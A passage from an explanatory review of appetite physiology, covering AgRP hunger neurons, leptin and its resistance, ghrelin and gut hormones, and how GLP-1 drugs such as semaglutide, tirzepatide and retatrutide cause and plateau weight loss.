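Chow quietens AgRP neurons in a hungry mouse but hardly affects them in a fed one, so some signal of need must influence the response to food. To test whether ghrelin provides this signal, Hu and colleagues removed the ghrelin receptor from AgRP neurons only (*Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, 2023). A peanut butter pellet quietened the neurons in fasted mice with the receptor but not in fasted mice without it. After six hours without food, the altered mice also took twice as long as mice with the receptor to find a buried piece of sweet cereal.

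So and colleagues conclude that ghrelin prepares the neurons to respond to food. There may also be a simpler explanation. Ghrelin raises AgRP activity, so neurons that cannot detect it may be less active during a fast and have less activity to lose. Unexpectedly, a wooden dowel also reduced the activity of these neurons in normal fasted mice, whereas the rubber stopper used by Chen's group in 2015 had not. The dowel was new to the mice, but Chen's group had let theirs get used to the stopper beforehand. A hungry mouse may treat an unfamiliar object as possible food until it has investigated the object.

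The neurons also anticipate a lack of food. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues, 2025) recorded AgRP neurons continuously for almost a day. On one day the researchers removed the food at lights-out, when mice normally begin to eat most. AgRP activity rose sharply within an hour, although blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin (a hormone from fat) had not significantly changed. Depleted energy stores are very unlikely to have caused such an early rise.

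Walker and colleagues traced the signal to cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus marked by the gene *Sim2*. These cells excite AgRP neurons directly. Their activity fell within seconds when a fasted mouse saw food, before it touched the pellet, and rose within an hour when the researchers removed food. They think the rise probably reflects a failed search for food. Silencing the cells over a long period persistently reduced how much mice ate, so anticipating a shortage seems to contribute to appetite in normal conditions as well as in emergencies.

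The same cells account for only part of the response to food. Their activity gradually recovered after food appeared, but AgRP neurons stay quiet throughout a meal, which again suggests that signals from the gut take over.

### Present need or need after the meal?

If AgRP neurons measured present need, their activity would change only as fast as the body's energy supply, but it would change whenever the mouse had reason to expect more or less food if they predicted the need remaining after the next meal.

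| Situation | Expected from present need | Expected from a forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry mouse sees chow | No change yet | Immediate fall | Immediate fall |
| Researchers remove the chow | Little change | Rise | Rise over several minutes |
| No food from the start of the night | Slow rise | Early rise | Rise within an hour |
| Hungry mouse sees food it cannot reach | No change | Small or brief fall | Brief fall |
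| Mouse keeps licking sucralose | No change | Dips fade as it learns | Dips continue |

The forecast explanation fits better in every case but the last. It also fits the weak response of fed mice to chow, since they do not expect to eat much of it. The signal of present need still matters because it sets the level from which the forecast starts. Fasting and ghrelin raise the neurons' activity and the expected meal lowers it, so a very hungry mouse should stay somewhat hungry if it expects a small meal but not if it expects a large one.

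The dips track the taste of food as the mouse swallows it, whether or not calories have followed that taste before, so they act more like a meter of intake than a forecast that the mouse revises. AgRP activity during a meal therefore combines a prediction that the gut can correct with a count of sweet or fatty mouthfuls. The gut corrects this count only indirectly, by changing the level from which the dips start.

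There is still some dispute over whether food cues or nutrients are the main influence on these neurons. Su and colleagues call nutrients the primary regulators because the neurons soon become active again without them, whereas Chen's 2015 recordings showed that almost the whole fall in activity comes before the first bite. The disagreement is largely about timing, since food cues dominate for the first few minutes and nutrients determine what happens afterwards. The gut's part of the response also seems to involve some prediction. Glat, Bowen and colleagues report in *AgRP neuron activity predicts and tracks the glycemic response to oral glucose* that after glucose enters the stomach, AgRP activity predicts the rise in blood glucose and then tracks it.

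Because AgRP neurons fall silent in anticipation of food, they can be quietened without a meal. If that quietening is a relief, a hungry mouse can get some relief from food behind bars. Hunger returns within 20 minutes, though, and a food that repeatedly fails to deliver calories loses its effect. This correction depends on a working signal from the gut, and *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports that the signal can weaken. In obese mice, dietary fat quietens the neurons less than it should, so they may remain active after a meal that has supplied plenty of energy.

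## Leptin, ghrelin and gut hormones as reports of energy stores

Food cues quieten AgRP neurons within seconds, but information about the energy need that sets their baseline activity reaches the brain more slowly, largely through hormones. Fat tissue releases leptin, and blood leptin levels roughly track the amount of body fat. The stomach releases ghrelin, which rises before meals. The pancreas and intestine release several other hormones as the body processes a meal.

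### A hormone predicted from joined mice

In 1959 G. R. Hervey joined pairs of rats by parabiosis, an operation that connects two animals under the skin so that a little blood passes between them. In each pair, the rat with a damaged ventromedial hypothalamus overate and became obese, while its partner ate less and lost weight. Ahima and Flier (2026) explain in *Leptin* that this suggested the damaged rat produced a large amount of some circulating factor but could no longer respond to it.

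Douglas Coleman, at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, used the same operation on two strains of obese mice. Mice of the ob/ob strain have two faulty copies of one gene, and db/db mice have two faulty copies of another, on a different chromosome. Both strains overeat and look alike. Coleman first joined a db/db mouse to a normal one, and the normal mouse died. In *A historical perspective on leptin* (2010), Coleman recalls blaming his surgery until he repeated the operation several times and only the normal mouse died each time. The normal mouse had no food in its stomach and no glycogen in its liver, while the db/db mouse's gut was distended with food.

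| Pair | Result | Coleman's inference |
|---|---|---|
| db/db with normal | The normal mouse starved | db/db mice make a satiety factor but do not respond to it |
| db/db with ob/ob | The ob/ob mouse starved, typically after 26 days | ob/ob mice respond to the factor |
| ob/ob with normal | Both usually lived, and the ob/ob mouse gained 10.4 g, against 18.4 g when joined to another ob/ob mouse | ob/ob mice make too little of the factor, and the normal partner supplies some |
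| Normal with normal | Both stayed healthy but had smaller fat pads | Fat may produce the factor |

The second pairing also ruled out the simpler explanation that, in the first, the heavier db/db mouse had dragged its partner away from the food. The ob/ob mice were about as heavy as the db/db mice and starved anyway. Coleman (1973), in *Effects of Parabiosis of Obese with Diabetes and Normal Mice*, had weaker evidence for the third pairing. He could weigh only the food the two mice ate together, and they ate 7.0 grams a day, against the 7.75 he would have expected from pairs of the same kind. Another researcher had also suggested that a livelier normal partner made the ob/ob mouse move about more.

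Coleman looked for the factor among fatty acids and extracts of fat but never found it, because it is a protein. Jeffrey Friedman's laboratory identified it in 1994 by tracing the faulty gene in ob/ob mice, and researchers named it leptin, from the Greek for thin. Leptin injections made ob/ob mice lose weight but did nothing for db/db mice, whose faulty gene turned out to encode the leptin receptor. The few people born unable to make leptin also become severely obese.

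An ob/ob mouse has no leptin however fat it becomes, so its leptin level does not reflect its energy stores. Its body behaves in several ways as if it were starving. Like a normal mouse during a fast, it is always hungry, infertile, short of thyroid hormone and high in stress hormones.

### Leptin falls faster than fat

In people who eat normally, blood leptin rises in proportion to body fat, but this relationship no longer holds after a day or two without food. *Correlation of Leptin in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* describes a 52-hour total fast that cut leptin by 72% in people with obesity and by 64% in people of normal weight. In that time a person uses perhaps 5,000 kilocalories, the energy in little more than half a kilogram of fat, which is a few per cent of what most adults carry.

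A partial fast has a smaller effect. *The Leptin System and Diet* reports that leptin fell by 27% in 34 young men who cut their energy intake by 62% for two days, regardless of how much weight each had lost. It rose again once they ate freely. *Systemic Adaptions to Extreme Caloric Restrictions of Different Durations in Humans* (Pietzner, Uluvar and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 12 volunteers who fasted for seven days, leptin was lowest on day four and then levelled off, although the volunteers must have continued to burn fat. They lost 1.6 kilograms of fat over the week.

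Leptin falls partly because less glucose reaches the blood, so the pancreas releases less insulin, and fat cells respond by releasing less leptin. The brain uses leptin to estimate the body's fat, but it also helps to set the leptin level, at least in mice. *POMC neurons expressing leptin receptors coordinate metabolic responses to fasting* describes an experiment on POMC neurons, which lie near the AgRP neurons and reduce eating when active. Researchers removed the leptin receptors from these neurons in adult mice and then withheld food for 48 hours. The mice lost as much fat as normal mice, but their leptin did not fall.

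During a fast, leptin is lower than the amount of stored fat would predict. This may be useful, because an animal that responded only after losing much of its fat would be late to save energy and look harder for food. Falling leptin is an early sign that fat stores will shrink if nothing changes, much as AgRP neurons become more active within an hour of a missed meal.

### Why low leptin has more effect than high leptin

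Ahima, Flier and colleagues proposed in 1996 that leptin's fall during starvation matters more than its rise. Researchers had first assumed that its main role was to prevent obesity by rising as fat accumulated and reducing appetite. The team withheld food from mice for two days and gave some of them leptin to keep its level from dropping. Untreated mice stopped ovulating or lost testosterone, their thyroid hormones fell and their stress hormones rose. Leptin prevented or greatly reduced these changes, and the treated mice also overate less when food returned. Both groups were equally short of energy, so the body's response to starvation depends partly on leptin.

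People respond similarly, though less completely. In *Leptin alters energy intake and fat mass but not energy expenditure* (2020), Chrysafi, Perakakis and colleagues analysed a trial in which 13 lean volunteers fasted for 72 hours twice, once with injections that replaced the leptin they had lost and once with a placebo. Allowed to eat freely at a meal afterwards, they ate 17.3% less after leptin than after the placebo, though still somewhat more than when they had not fasted. Across all the conditions, people with less leptin ate more, but above about 10 nanograms per millilitre, extra leptin made little difference.

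Chrysafi and colleagues also followed lean women whose leptin was low because of strenuous exercise. Women who took leptin for 36 weeks lost 3.8 kilograms of fat, and the researchers had to reduce some doses to prevent further loss. This sensor tampering was harmful because the injections raised the leptin reading while shrinking the fat stores of women who had little to spare. Ahima and Flier report that the same treatment restored normal menstrual cycles in 75% of women who continued it for two years. This again shows the body responding to the signal rather than to the energy it represents.

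The evidence on energy expenditure is less consistent. Chrysafi and colleagues found that leptin did not change energy expenditure in fasting or lean volunteers. But in another study, which Ahima and Flier cite, people who had lost 10% of their weight burned less energy than before, and a low dose of leptin reversed the drop. Leptin may have this effect only after longer weight loss.

High leptin has much less effect than low leptin. Zachary Knight, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues used pumps to give ob/ob mice, which lack leptin, a constant, normal level of the hormone. This brought the mice to a normal weight, and the researchers then switched them to a high-fat diet. They gained no more weight than normal mice on the same diet, whose leptin rose as they fattened, so the rise did little or nothing to limit obesity.

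Ahima and Flier suggest that natural selection favoured this asymmetry. Where food was often scarce, an animal whose appetite shut down whenever it gained fat could not have built up reserves for the next famine. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

Something else seems to limit fat gain when leptin does not. In a similar experiment, researchers force-fed ob/ob mice while holding their leptin constant. When the force-feeding ended, the mice ate very little until their fat returned to normal. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes a related result from 1984, in which rats joined to tube-overfed partners lost a lot of fat without eating significantly less. Nobody has yet identified the signals responsible.

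### Injecting leptin into people with obesity

Heymsfield, Greenberg and colleagues (1999) ran the first large trial of leptin as a treatment, reported in *Recombinant Leptin for Weight Loss in Obese and Lean Adults*. They randomly assigned 54 lean and 73 obese adults to inject a placebo or one of four doses of leptin every morning. The lean volunteers followed a diet meant to keep their weight steady, and the obese volunteers followed a diet that supplied 500 kilocalories a day less than they needed. After four weeks, the obese volunteers could continue for another 20 weeks.

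Weight loss increased with the dose. At four weeks, the average loss ranged from 0.4 kilograms on the placebo to 1.9 kilograms on 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. At 24 weeks, it ranged from 0.7 kilograms on the lowest dose to 7.1 kilograms on the highest. Almost all the weight lost on the two highest doses was fat. Starting leptin levels did not predict who would lose weight.

The average loss of 7.1 kilograms came from eight people, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so some lost a lot of weight and others little or none. *Leptin for Weight Loss*, a commentary on the trial, reports that one group taking the highest dose in a more concentrated form had such severe skin reactions that the researchers stopped enrolling people in it and left it out of the analysis. Of the seven placebo-controlled trials of leptin in common obesity that Ahima and Flier list, six found no significant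 effect on weight and one found a mild loss.

### Leptin resistance

Most people and animals with obesity have high leptin and lose little or no weight when given more, a condition called leptin resistance. Their leptin levels still reflect the amount of fat quite accurately, but the brain responds too weakly to bring fat back down.

Leptin resistance in common obesity is only partial. If it were complete, obese people would be infertile and as fat as db/db mice. A drug that blocks leptin receptors makes obese mice eat even more, so their own leptin must still be limiting how much they eat.

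High leptin itself seems to cause the resistance. Knight's mice with constant leptin became as fat as the others on the high-fat diet but still lost weight when they received extra leptin. In normal mice, therefore, resistance probably stops rising leptin from opposing weight gain rather than starting the gain, so the result is much the same as if leptin had never risen. One known mechanism is a protein called SOCS3, which cells make in response to leptin and which blocks the leptin receptor's signal. Mice without SOCS3 in their neurons respond more strongly to leptin and gain less weight on a fatty diet. In obese mice, antibodies that removed some of the leptin restored sensitivity to it and slowed weight gain.

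In *A cellular and molecular basis of leptin resistance* (2025), Tan, Hedbacker and colleagues in Friedman's laboratory proposed a more specific cause. They found that leptin lowered blood levels of two amino acids, leucine and methionine, only in mice that responded to the hormone. Both amino acids activate mTOR, an enzyme that promotes growth when nutrients are plentiful, so the researchers suspected that too much mTOR activity was blocking leptin's effect. They tested this with rapamycin, a drug that inhibits mTOR.

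Over ten weeks, obese mice on rapamycin ate 149 grams of food and lost 28% of their weight, while untreated obese mice ate 187 grams and gained 4%. The drug did not reduce eating or the proportion of fat in ob/ob or db/db mice, so its effect on fat appears to require working leptin signals. Rapamycin also restored the response to injected leptin. To test whether weight loss alone explained this, the experiment included other obese mice that received only as much food as the rapamycin group ate. When both groups then received leptin, the mice on rapamycin lost 2.1% of their weight and the food-restricted mice gained 2.4%.

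The group traced the effect to POMC neurons. Raising mTOR activity in these neurons caused leptin resistance, and disabling mTOR's activators in them reduced weight gain on the fatty diet. The results in mice are strong, but rapamycin is an unlikely treatment for obesity because it also reduced the mice's lean mass and worsened their control of blood glucose. *Restoring leptin sensitivity in metabolic and extra-metabolic leptin resistance* adds that such drugs suppress the immune system in people.

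Earlier experiments suggested the opposite. *Leptin signaling and its central role in energy homeostasis* reports that leptin infused into the brain increases mTOR activity, and that rapamycin largely removes leptin's effect on appetite. A difference between lean and obese animals cannot fully explain the conflict, because Tan, Hedbacker and colleagues found that in lean mice, two weeks of rapamycin made a low dose of leptin as effective as a dose four times higher. Perhaps a brief rise in mTOR activity helps pass on leptin's signal and a lasting rise weakens it, but that would need a direct test.

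In *Leptin-sensitive hypothalamic Lepr+/Glp1r+ neurons limit hyperphagia and weight gain in diet-induced obesity*, Belmont-Rausch, Kapel and colleagues (2026) accept that POMC neurons stop responding directly to extra leptin in obesity, but they found another type of neuron that does respond. These neurons have receptors for both leptin and the gut hormone GLP-1, and many lie in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which probably passes taste signals to AgRP neurons. The team stained brain tissue from only three mice per group for a marker of active leptin signalling. The marker appeared in 21% of these neurons in obese mice and 0.3% in lean mice, while it increased only slightly in POMC and AgRP neurons.

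These neurons inhibit AgRP neurons. After the leptin receptor was removed from them, injected leptin no longer reduced eating, and mice overate more on a palatable diet. This would explain why obese mice eat even more when a drug blocks leptin. None of the neuron types showed less leptin signalling in obese mice than in lean ones, but in most of them signalling had failed to increase as leptin rose, which changes the meaning of leptin resistance.

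Researchers have also proposed causes of leptin resistance outside these cells. *Central leptin pathways in metabolic homeostasis* describes neurons without leptin receptors that promote obesity when overactive, even though leptin signalling is intact. It also describes cells that may carry too little leptin from the blood into the hypothalamus. Ahima and Flier conclude that the cause of resistance in common human obesity is still unknown.

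### Ghrelin and the expected meal

Ghrelin comes mainly from cells in the upper part of the stomach. It strongly activates its receptor only after an enzyme attaches a fatty acid to it, usually octanoic acid. A blood test that measures ghrelin with and without the fatty acid together can therefore miss a change in the active form. *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ghrelin as the only known gut hormone that stimulates appetite.

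Ghrelin rises during a fast and falls after eating, but its timing suggests that it does not measure how much energy the body needs. In people who eat at regular hours, it climbs before each meal and drops within about an hour of eating. When they skip a meal, it still rises around the usual time and then falls, even though their energy stores are lower than before.

Longer fasts give similar results. In the seven-day fast, leptin fell sharply while ghrelin did not change significantly, although Pietzner and colleagues took blood only once a day, in the early morning, and would have missed any rise before mealtimes. In *Changes in Body Composition, Energy Metabolites and Electrolytes During Winter Survival Training*, soldiers' leptin had clearly fallen by day six of training on too little food, but their ghrelin stayed almost constant.

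Ghrelin levels partly reflect energy stores, since people with obesity tend to have less ghrelin and dieters' levels often rise as they lose weight. But the body can regulate its weight without it. Mice born without ghrelin eat about the normal amount and grow to a normal size, whereas mice born without leptin become extremely obese. Other signals might compensate for missing ghrelin during development, so this does not prove that ghrelin is unimportant in normal animals. It probably does more when food is very scarce, since mice that cannot activate it have dangerously low blood glucose after several days on a severely restricted diet.

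Ghrelin seems to prepare an animal to look for food at its usual mealtimes, which fits its effect on AgRP neurons. High ghrelin accompanies constant hunger in Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder, but it does not guarantee that a person will eat, since it is also often high in anorexia nervosa.

### Hormones released during a meal

The pancreas releases insulin mainly in response to blood glucose. It also releases a small amount before a meal, in anticipation of sugar that may not arrive. Insulin levels tend to be higher in people with more fat, so like leptin, insulin partly reflects long-term energy stores.

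The upper intestine releases CCK, which ended sham meals in rats, mostly in response to fat and protein. Peptide YY (PYY) and glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) come mostly from further down the gut, although their levels start to rise early in a meal. All three reduce appetite. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing one group of vagal nerve endings in the gut weakened the effect of CCK on eating but not that of liraglutide, a drug that imitates GLP-1. CCK and GLP-1 signals can therefore reach the brain by different routes.

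None of these gut hormones measures body fat. A lean person and an obese person who eat the same lunch both release them, and a person with large reserves has low PYY after a few days without food. Changes to the gut can also distort these signals. After gastric bypass surgery, the same meal releases much more PYY and GLP-1. A long-term high-fat diet weakens the response because, according to Sun and colleagues, it makes the vagal endings that respond to CCK less sensitive.

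| Signal | Nominal message | Actual trigger | Delay | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leptin | How much fat the body has | Amount of fat, recent eating and insulin | Falls within a day or two of fasting; otherwise follows fat over weeks | Falls much faster than fat in a fast; has little effect when high |
| Ghrelin | The body needs food | Time since eating and usual mealtimes | Rises before a meal; falls within about an hour of eating | Rises at a usual mealtime whatever the stores; changes little over a week's fast |
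| Insulin | Glucose has entered the blood | Blood glucose, gut hormones, and the sight or taste of food | Minutes | Rises slightly for food that never reaches the gut; stays high in insulin resistance |
| CCK | Fat and protein have reached the intestine | Products of fat and protein digestion | Minutes | A single amino acid can trigger it; a long-term high-fat diet weakens its effect |
| PYY | A meal is in the intestine | Nutrients in the intestine and early signals from higher up | Rises within the first half hour or so; lasts for hours | Falls in a fast even when fat stores are large; bypass surgery exaggerates it |
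| Natural GLP-1 | Sugar, fat or protein has reached the intestine | Nutrients in the intestine | Minutes | Enzymes break most of it down within minutes; bypass surgery exaggerates it |

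## GLP-1 drugs as deliberate changes to a satiety signal

Leptin injections did little for most people with obesity, whose leptin was already high. GLP-1 has been a much better basis for drugs, even though the natural hormone seems to have little influence on body weight. People who take drugs that imitate GLP-1 are deliberately changing a satiety signal. These drugs cause weight losses approaching those of stomach surgery, mainly by reducing appetite.

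### Making a hormone last

Natural GLP-1 has a half-life of about a minute and a half in the blood, because the enzyme DPP-4 cuts it and the kidneys filter it out. It makes the pancreas release insulin, so doctors wanted to use it as a diabetes drug, but that required a steady level. An early solution was exendin-4, which is found in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. According to the review *For Weight Loss*, exendin-4 shares about 53% of its sequence with human GLP-1 and activates the same receptor. DPP-4 cannot cut exendin-4, so it lasts for hours. The first GLP-1 drug, exenatide, is a synthetic version of exendin-4 that US regulators approved for type 2 diabetes in 2005.

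Knudsen and Lau (2019), in *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide*, describe how their team at Novo Nordisk modified the human hormone GLP-1. They attached a fatty acid to it so that it would stick to albumin, an abundant blood protein that carries fatty acids and lasts for weeks. This protected the hormone from both the enzyme DPP-4 and the kidneys. But tight binding weakened the drug, probably because only unattached molecules can activate the receptor. The team tried fatty acids of different lengths at different points on the hormone's amino acid chain. Their first success was liraglutide, which people inject once a day. For semaglutide, they also replaced the amino acid that makes GLP-1 vulnerable to DPP-4, and chose a fatty acid and linker that combined stronger binding to albumin with a strong effect on the receptor. Semaglutide has a half-life of about seven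 days, so people inject it once a week.

### A constant level in place of a pulse

*Kidney effects of Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 (GLP1)* gives the concentration of the main natural form of GLP-1 as 7.6 picomoles per litre during fasting and 41.6 ninety minutes after eating. Injected semaglutide reaches an average of about 30,000 picomoles per litre, according to Hengist, Sciarrillo and colleagues (2023) in *Discordance between gut-derived appetite hormones and energy intake in humans*. That is roughly 700 times the level after a meal, although the difference in effect is probably smaller because albumin binds much of the drug. Semaglutide falls by only about half in the week between injections, whether or not the person eats, so its level gives no information about meals.

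The drugs may also reach receptors that the intestine's GLP-1 does not. Beutler (2026), in *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis*, explains that the natural hormone probably acts close to the cells that release it because it breaks down quickly. The brainstem makes its own GLP-1. Semaglutide lasts long enough to reach brain regions that lack the usual blood-brain barrier.

Blocking natural GLP-1 has surprisingly little effect on eating. Beutler reports that mice without the GLP-1 receptor eat normally and have a normal weight on ordinary chow, as do mice whose intestines cannot make the hormone. Blocking the receptor in people did not make them eat more after a standard meal.

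Hengist and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks and eat a low-carbohydrate diet for two weeks and a low-fat diet for two weeks, in random order. After breakfasts with equal calories, active GLP-1 averaged 2.6 times higher on the low-carbohydrate diet. The satiety hormone PYY was also higher and ghrelin was lower, which should have reduced appetite. Yet the volunteers ate 551 kilocalories more over the rest of that day than on the low-fat diet. The diets differed in other ways, including calories per gram, so natural GLP-1 may still reduce appetite, but the experiment shows that other features of food can easily outweigh normal changes in the hormone.

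### Stomach, vagus nerve and hindbrain

GLP-1 drugs slow stomach emptying by acting on receptors in the vagus nerve. This should keep a meal filling for longer, but it explains little of the weight loss. Beutler describes mice that lacked the receptor in this nerve and still lost weight on liraglutide or semaglutide, while mice that lacked it in the brain lost none on liraglutide.

The most important site for the weight loss caused by GLP-1 drugs seems to be the part of the hindbrain that receives signals from the vagus nerve. When researchers destroyed the cells with GLP-1 receptors there, semaglutide no longer made obese mice lose weight. Destroying cells with these receptors in the arcuate nucleus, where AgRP neurons lie, did not prevent the weight loss.

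GLP-1 drugs have different effects in two neighbouring parts of the hindbrain. In the nucleus of the solitary tract, cells with the GLP-1 receptor produce fullness without discomfort. In the area postrema, which detects toxins in the blood, cells with the receptor make mice avoid a taste that they associate with the drug. Smith and Gibbs showed in the 1970s that CCK did not turn rats against saccharin, but liraglutide does cause taste aversion.

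A drug that acted only on the first group of cells might therefore reduce appetite without nausea, but the evidence conflicts on whether it would work. Destroying the area postrema did not reduce liraglutide's effect on weight in rats. But in mice, liraglutide caused no lasting weight loss when the receptor was only in the solitary tract, and caused both weight loss and aversion when the receptor was in the area postrema. Some of the weight loss may therefore come from a signal that normally warns of poison. Most patients have some stomach or bowel side effects, and about 5% stop treatment because of them.

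### Drug doses quieten hunger neurons

In the mouse study *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025), Beutler's group tested whether AgRP neurons need GLP-1 to respond to nutrients. Incretins are gut hormones that increase insulin release after eating, and the main two are GLP-1 and GIP. The researchers infused nutrients into the stomach while recording the neurons. When they blocked the GLP-1 receptor, nutrients quietened the neurons as usual. Blocking the GIP receptor weakened the response to glucose and to a mixed liquid meal, but not to fat. Natural GIP, but not natural GLP-1, therefore seems to help carry the gut's signal about sugar to these neurons.

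Exendin-4 and a GIP drug each quietened the AgRP neurons. Giving both together quietened them more than exendin-4 alone and reduced eating further. Stimulating the neurons with light partly restored the appetite of treated mice. This suggests that the drugs work partly through these neurons, although the light might have made the mice eat by a separate route.

AgRP neuron activity also fell less in the treated mice when chow appeared, as expected of mice that were about to eat less. The neurons' response to nutrients in the stomach did not change significantly, so they could still detect a real meal.

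*Novel neural pathways targeted by GLP-1R agonists and bariatric surgery* reviews earlier recordings in which neither injected GLP-1 nor liraglutide changed AgRP activity. The 2025 study suggests that liraglutide enters the blood too slowly for a short recording to show its effect. Natural GLP-1 may have broken down too fast.

### Feeling full before eating

In *GLP-1 Increases pre-ingestive satiation via hypothalamic circuits in mice and humans* (2024), researchers in Seoul enrolled 40 people with obesity and raised their liraglutide dose over four weeks to 2.4 milligrams a day. Each person took the same meal test on and off the drug and answered questionnaires at the start, before tasting the food, while tasting it and after eating. They felt fuller on the drug even before they ate.

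This result is tentative. The study compared the drug with no drug rather than a placebo, and analyzed only 28 people. The researchers excluded anyone who ate over 30 grams more on the drug or gained more than 5% in weight, which would tend to remove people for whom the drug did not work.

The mouse experiments suggest a mechanism. Neurons with the GLP-1 receptor in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which inhibit AgRP neurons, became active before mice ate, and stimulating them with light caused satiation. A GLP-1 drug raised their activity only while the mice were engaged in eating behaviour. So although the drug's level in the blood is steady, part of its effect depends on food, because it strengthens an existing brain response. These neurons may contribute only modestly, since Beutler reports that reducing the receptor in this region only slightly weakened liraglutide's effect on eating over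 24 hours.

### Trial results and new drugs

The main semaglutide trial, STEP 1, randomly assigned 1,961 adults without diabetes to 2.4 milligrams of the drug or a placebo once a week for 68 weeks. All had obesity, or were overweight with a related illness, and both groups received help with diet and exercise. Tirzepatide, which activates the GIP receptor as well as the GLP-1 receptor, caused more weight loss in a similar trial, SURMOUNT-1. Retatrutide also activates the glucagon receptor, and HCPLive's *Retatrutide Meets Weight Loss Endpoints in Phase 3 Obesity Trial* (2026) reports the largest average loss of the three.

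| Drug and highest dose | Trial | Adults enrolled | Average weight change on the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide, 2.4 mg weekly injection | STEP 1, 68 weeks | 1,961 without diabetes | −14.9% | −2.4% |
| Tirzepatide, 15 mg weekly injection | SURMOUNT-1, 72 weeks | 2,539 without diabetes | −20.9% | −3.1% |
| Retatrutide, 12 mg weekly injection | TRIUMPH-1, 80 weeks | 2,339 without diabetes | −28.3% | −2.2% |
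| Retatrutide, 12 mg weekly injection | TRIUMPH-2, 80 weeks | 1,152 with type 2 diabetes | −20.8% | −4.0% |
| Orforglipron, daily pill | ATTAIN-1, 72 weeks | 3,127 | −12.4% | −0.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the trials differed in length and in how they counted people who stopped treatment. For orforglipron, for example, ChemXplore's *FDA approves Lilly's Foundayo (orforglipron), oral GLP‑1 for anytime dosing* gives a weight loss of 11.1% against 2.1% with all participants counted. EconoTimes' *Lilly Reports Retatrutide Delivered Greater Weight Loss Than Zepbound* reports a direct comparison of two of the injections, in which people lost an average of 30.8 kilograms on retatrutide and 24.0 on tirzepatide over 80 weeks.

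Retatrutide was still experimental in late 2026. Its maker, Eli Lilly, plans to apply for US approval in the first quarter of 2027 (HCPLive, *Retatrutide Meets Phase 3 Weight-Loss Endpoints in 2 Obesity Trials*, 2026). In the TRIUMPH-1 trial, 42.4% of people on the highest dose had nausea and 25.3% vomited (Patient Care Online, 2026).

The US FDA (2026) approved orforglipron, a small-molecule pill that people can take without fasting first. The UK approved it on 10 August, as Bone (2026) reports in *MHRA approves orforglipron weight-loss pill*, and a committee of the European Medicines Agency has recommended approval. Semaglutide also comes as a pill, and people taking 25 milligrams a day in the OASIS 4 trial lost an average of 16.6% of their body weight. According to BioSpace's *Eli Lilly's oral obesity pill approved, kicking off renewed Novo rivalry*, nobody has compared the two pills directly.

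### Why the weight loss stops

Weight loss on these drugs slows and eventually stops even if the person keeps taking them. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, explains this with a model in which two forces act on appetite. The treatment pushes daily intake down by an amount P, and each kilogram of lost weight pushes it back up by an amount k. After a loss of L kilograms:

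change in daily intake = −P + kL

The body also burns about 25 fewer kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost. Weight stops falling once energy use has dropped as much as intake, at a loss of about L = P / (k + 25). Hall fitted P and k to the average results of published trials, and the last column shows the losses the formula gives for those values.

| Treatment | P (kcal per day) | k (kcal per day, per kg lost) | Approximate plateau |
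|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction | 830 | 82 | 8 kg |
| Semaglutide, 2.4 mg | 1,300 | 49 | 18 kg |
| Tirzepatide, 10 mg | 1,560 | 48 | 21 kg |
| Gastric bypass | 3,600 | 58 | 43 kg |

Without treatment, Hall puts k at 95. If semaglutide had not changed k, weight loss would plateau at about 11 kilograms instead of 18. The drug therefore seems both to suppress appetite and to weaken the rise in appetite that normally follows weight loss. The weaker response also delays the plateau, to about two years in the model compared with one year for dieting. In practice the plateau may come sooner, since weight levelled off at weeks 60 to 68 in the semaglutide trial STEP 4.

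Falling energy use is another proposed cause of the plateau. *Beyond GLP-1 Agonists* calls it the most plausible explanation, because the drugs do not raise energy expenditure. In Hall's model, however, lower energy use balances only about a third of semaglutide's effect at the plateau, or 440 of 1,300 kilocalories, and returning appetite cancels the other 860. Hall estimated these figures from average weights, without measurements of what people on the drugs ate.

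### What happens when people stop

*Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide* followed 327 people from the STEP 1 trial for a year after all treatment ended. Those who had taken semaglutide had lost 17.3% of their weight by the end of treatment. This was more than the average for the whole trial, probably because the extension included only people who had completed treatment. A year later, they had regained 11.6 percentage points and were 5.6% below their starting weight. Most of the improvements in heart and metabolic risk factors had faded.

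*Once-weekly 2.4 mg Semaglutide for Weight Management in Obesity* describes STEP 4, which tested withdrawal more directly. After 20 weeks on semaglutide, 803 people had lost an average of 10.6% of their body weight. Researchers then randomly assigned them to continue or to switch to a placebo. Over the next 48 weeks, those who continued lost another 7.9% and those on the placebo gained 6.9%, although both groups still had help with diet and exercise. In SURMOUNT-4, a similar trial of tirzepatide, people who continued after 36 weeks lost another 5.5% and those who stopped gained 14.0%.

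GLP-1 drugs may only mask the body's signal of a deficit. *The Incretin Mirage* argues that suppressing appetite "merely conceals, rather than corrects" the biology of obesity, so the old weight returns when the drug leaves the body. Alternatively, treatment may lower the weight the body defends. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* points out that regain in the STEP 1 extension slowed before people reached their starting weight, which might mean they were leveling off at a lower one. But a single year of follow-up cannot show where their weight would have settled.

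Withdrawal trials alone cannot show whether a GLP-1 drug lowers the defended weight or masks the deficit, because weight would return afterwards in either case. The drug might lower the defended weight only while it is present, as a fever raises the defended temperature only while it lasts. Telling the two apart would require disturbing people's weight during treatment. If a person at the plateau were briefly overfed and then returned to it without trying, the body would be defending the lower weight. In Hall's model the person would return, though more slowly than usual because k is smaller. So the model includes both a lower defended weight and a partly masked deficit.

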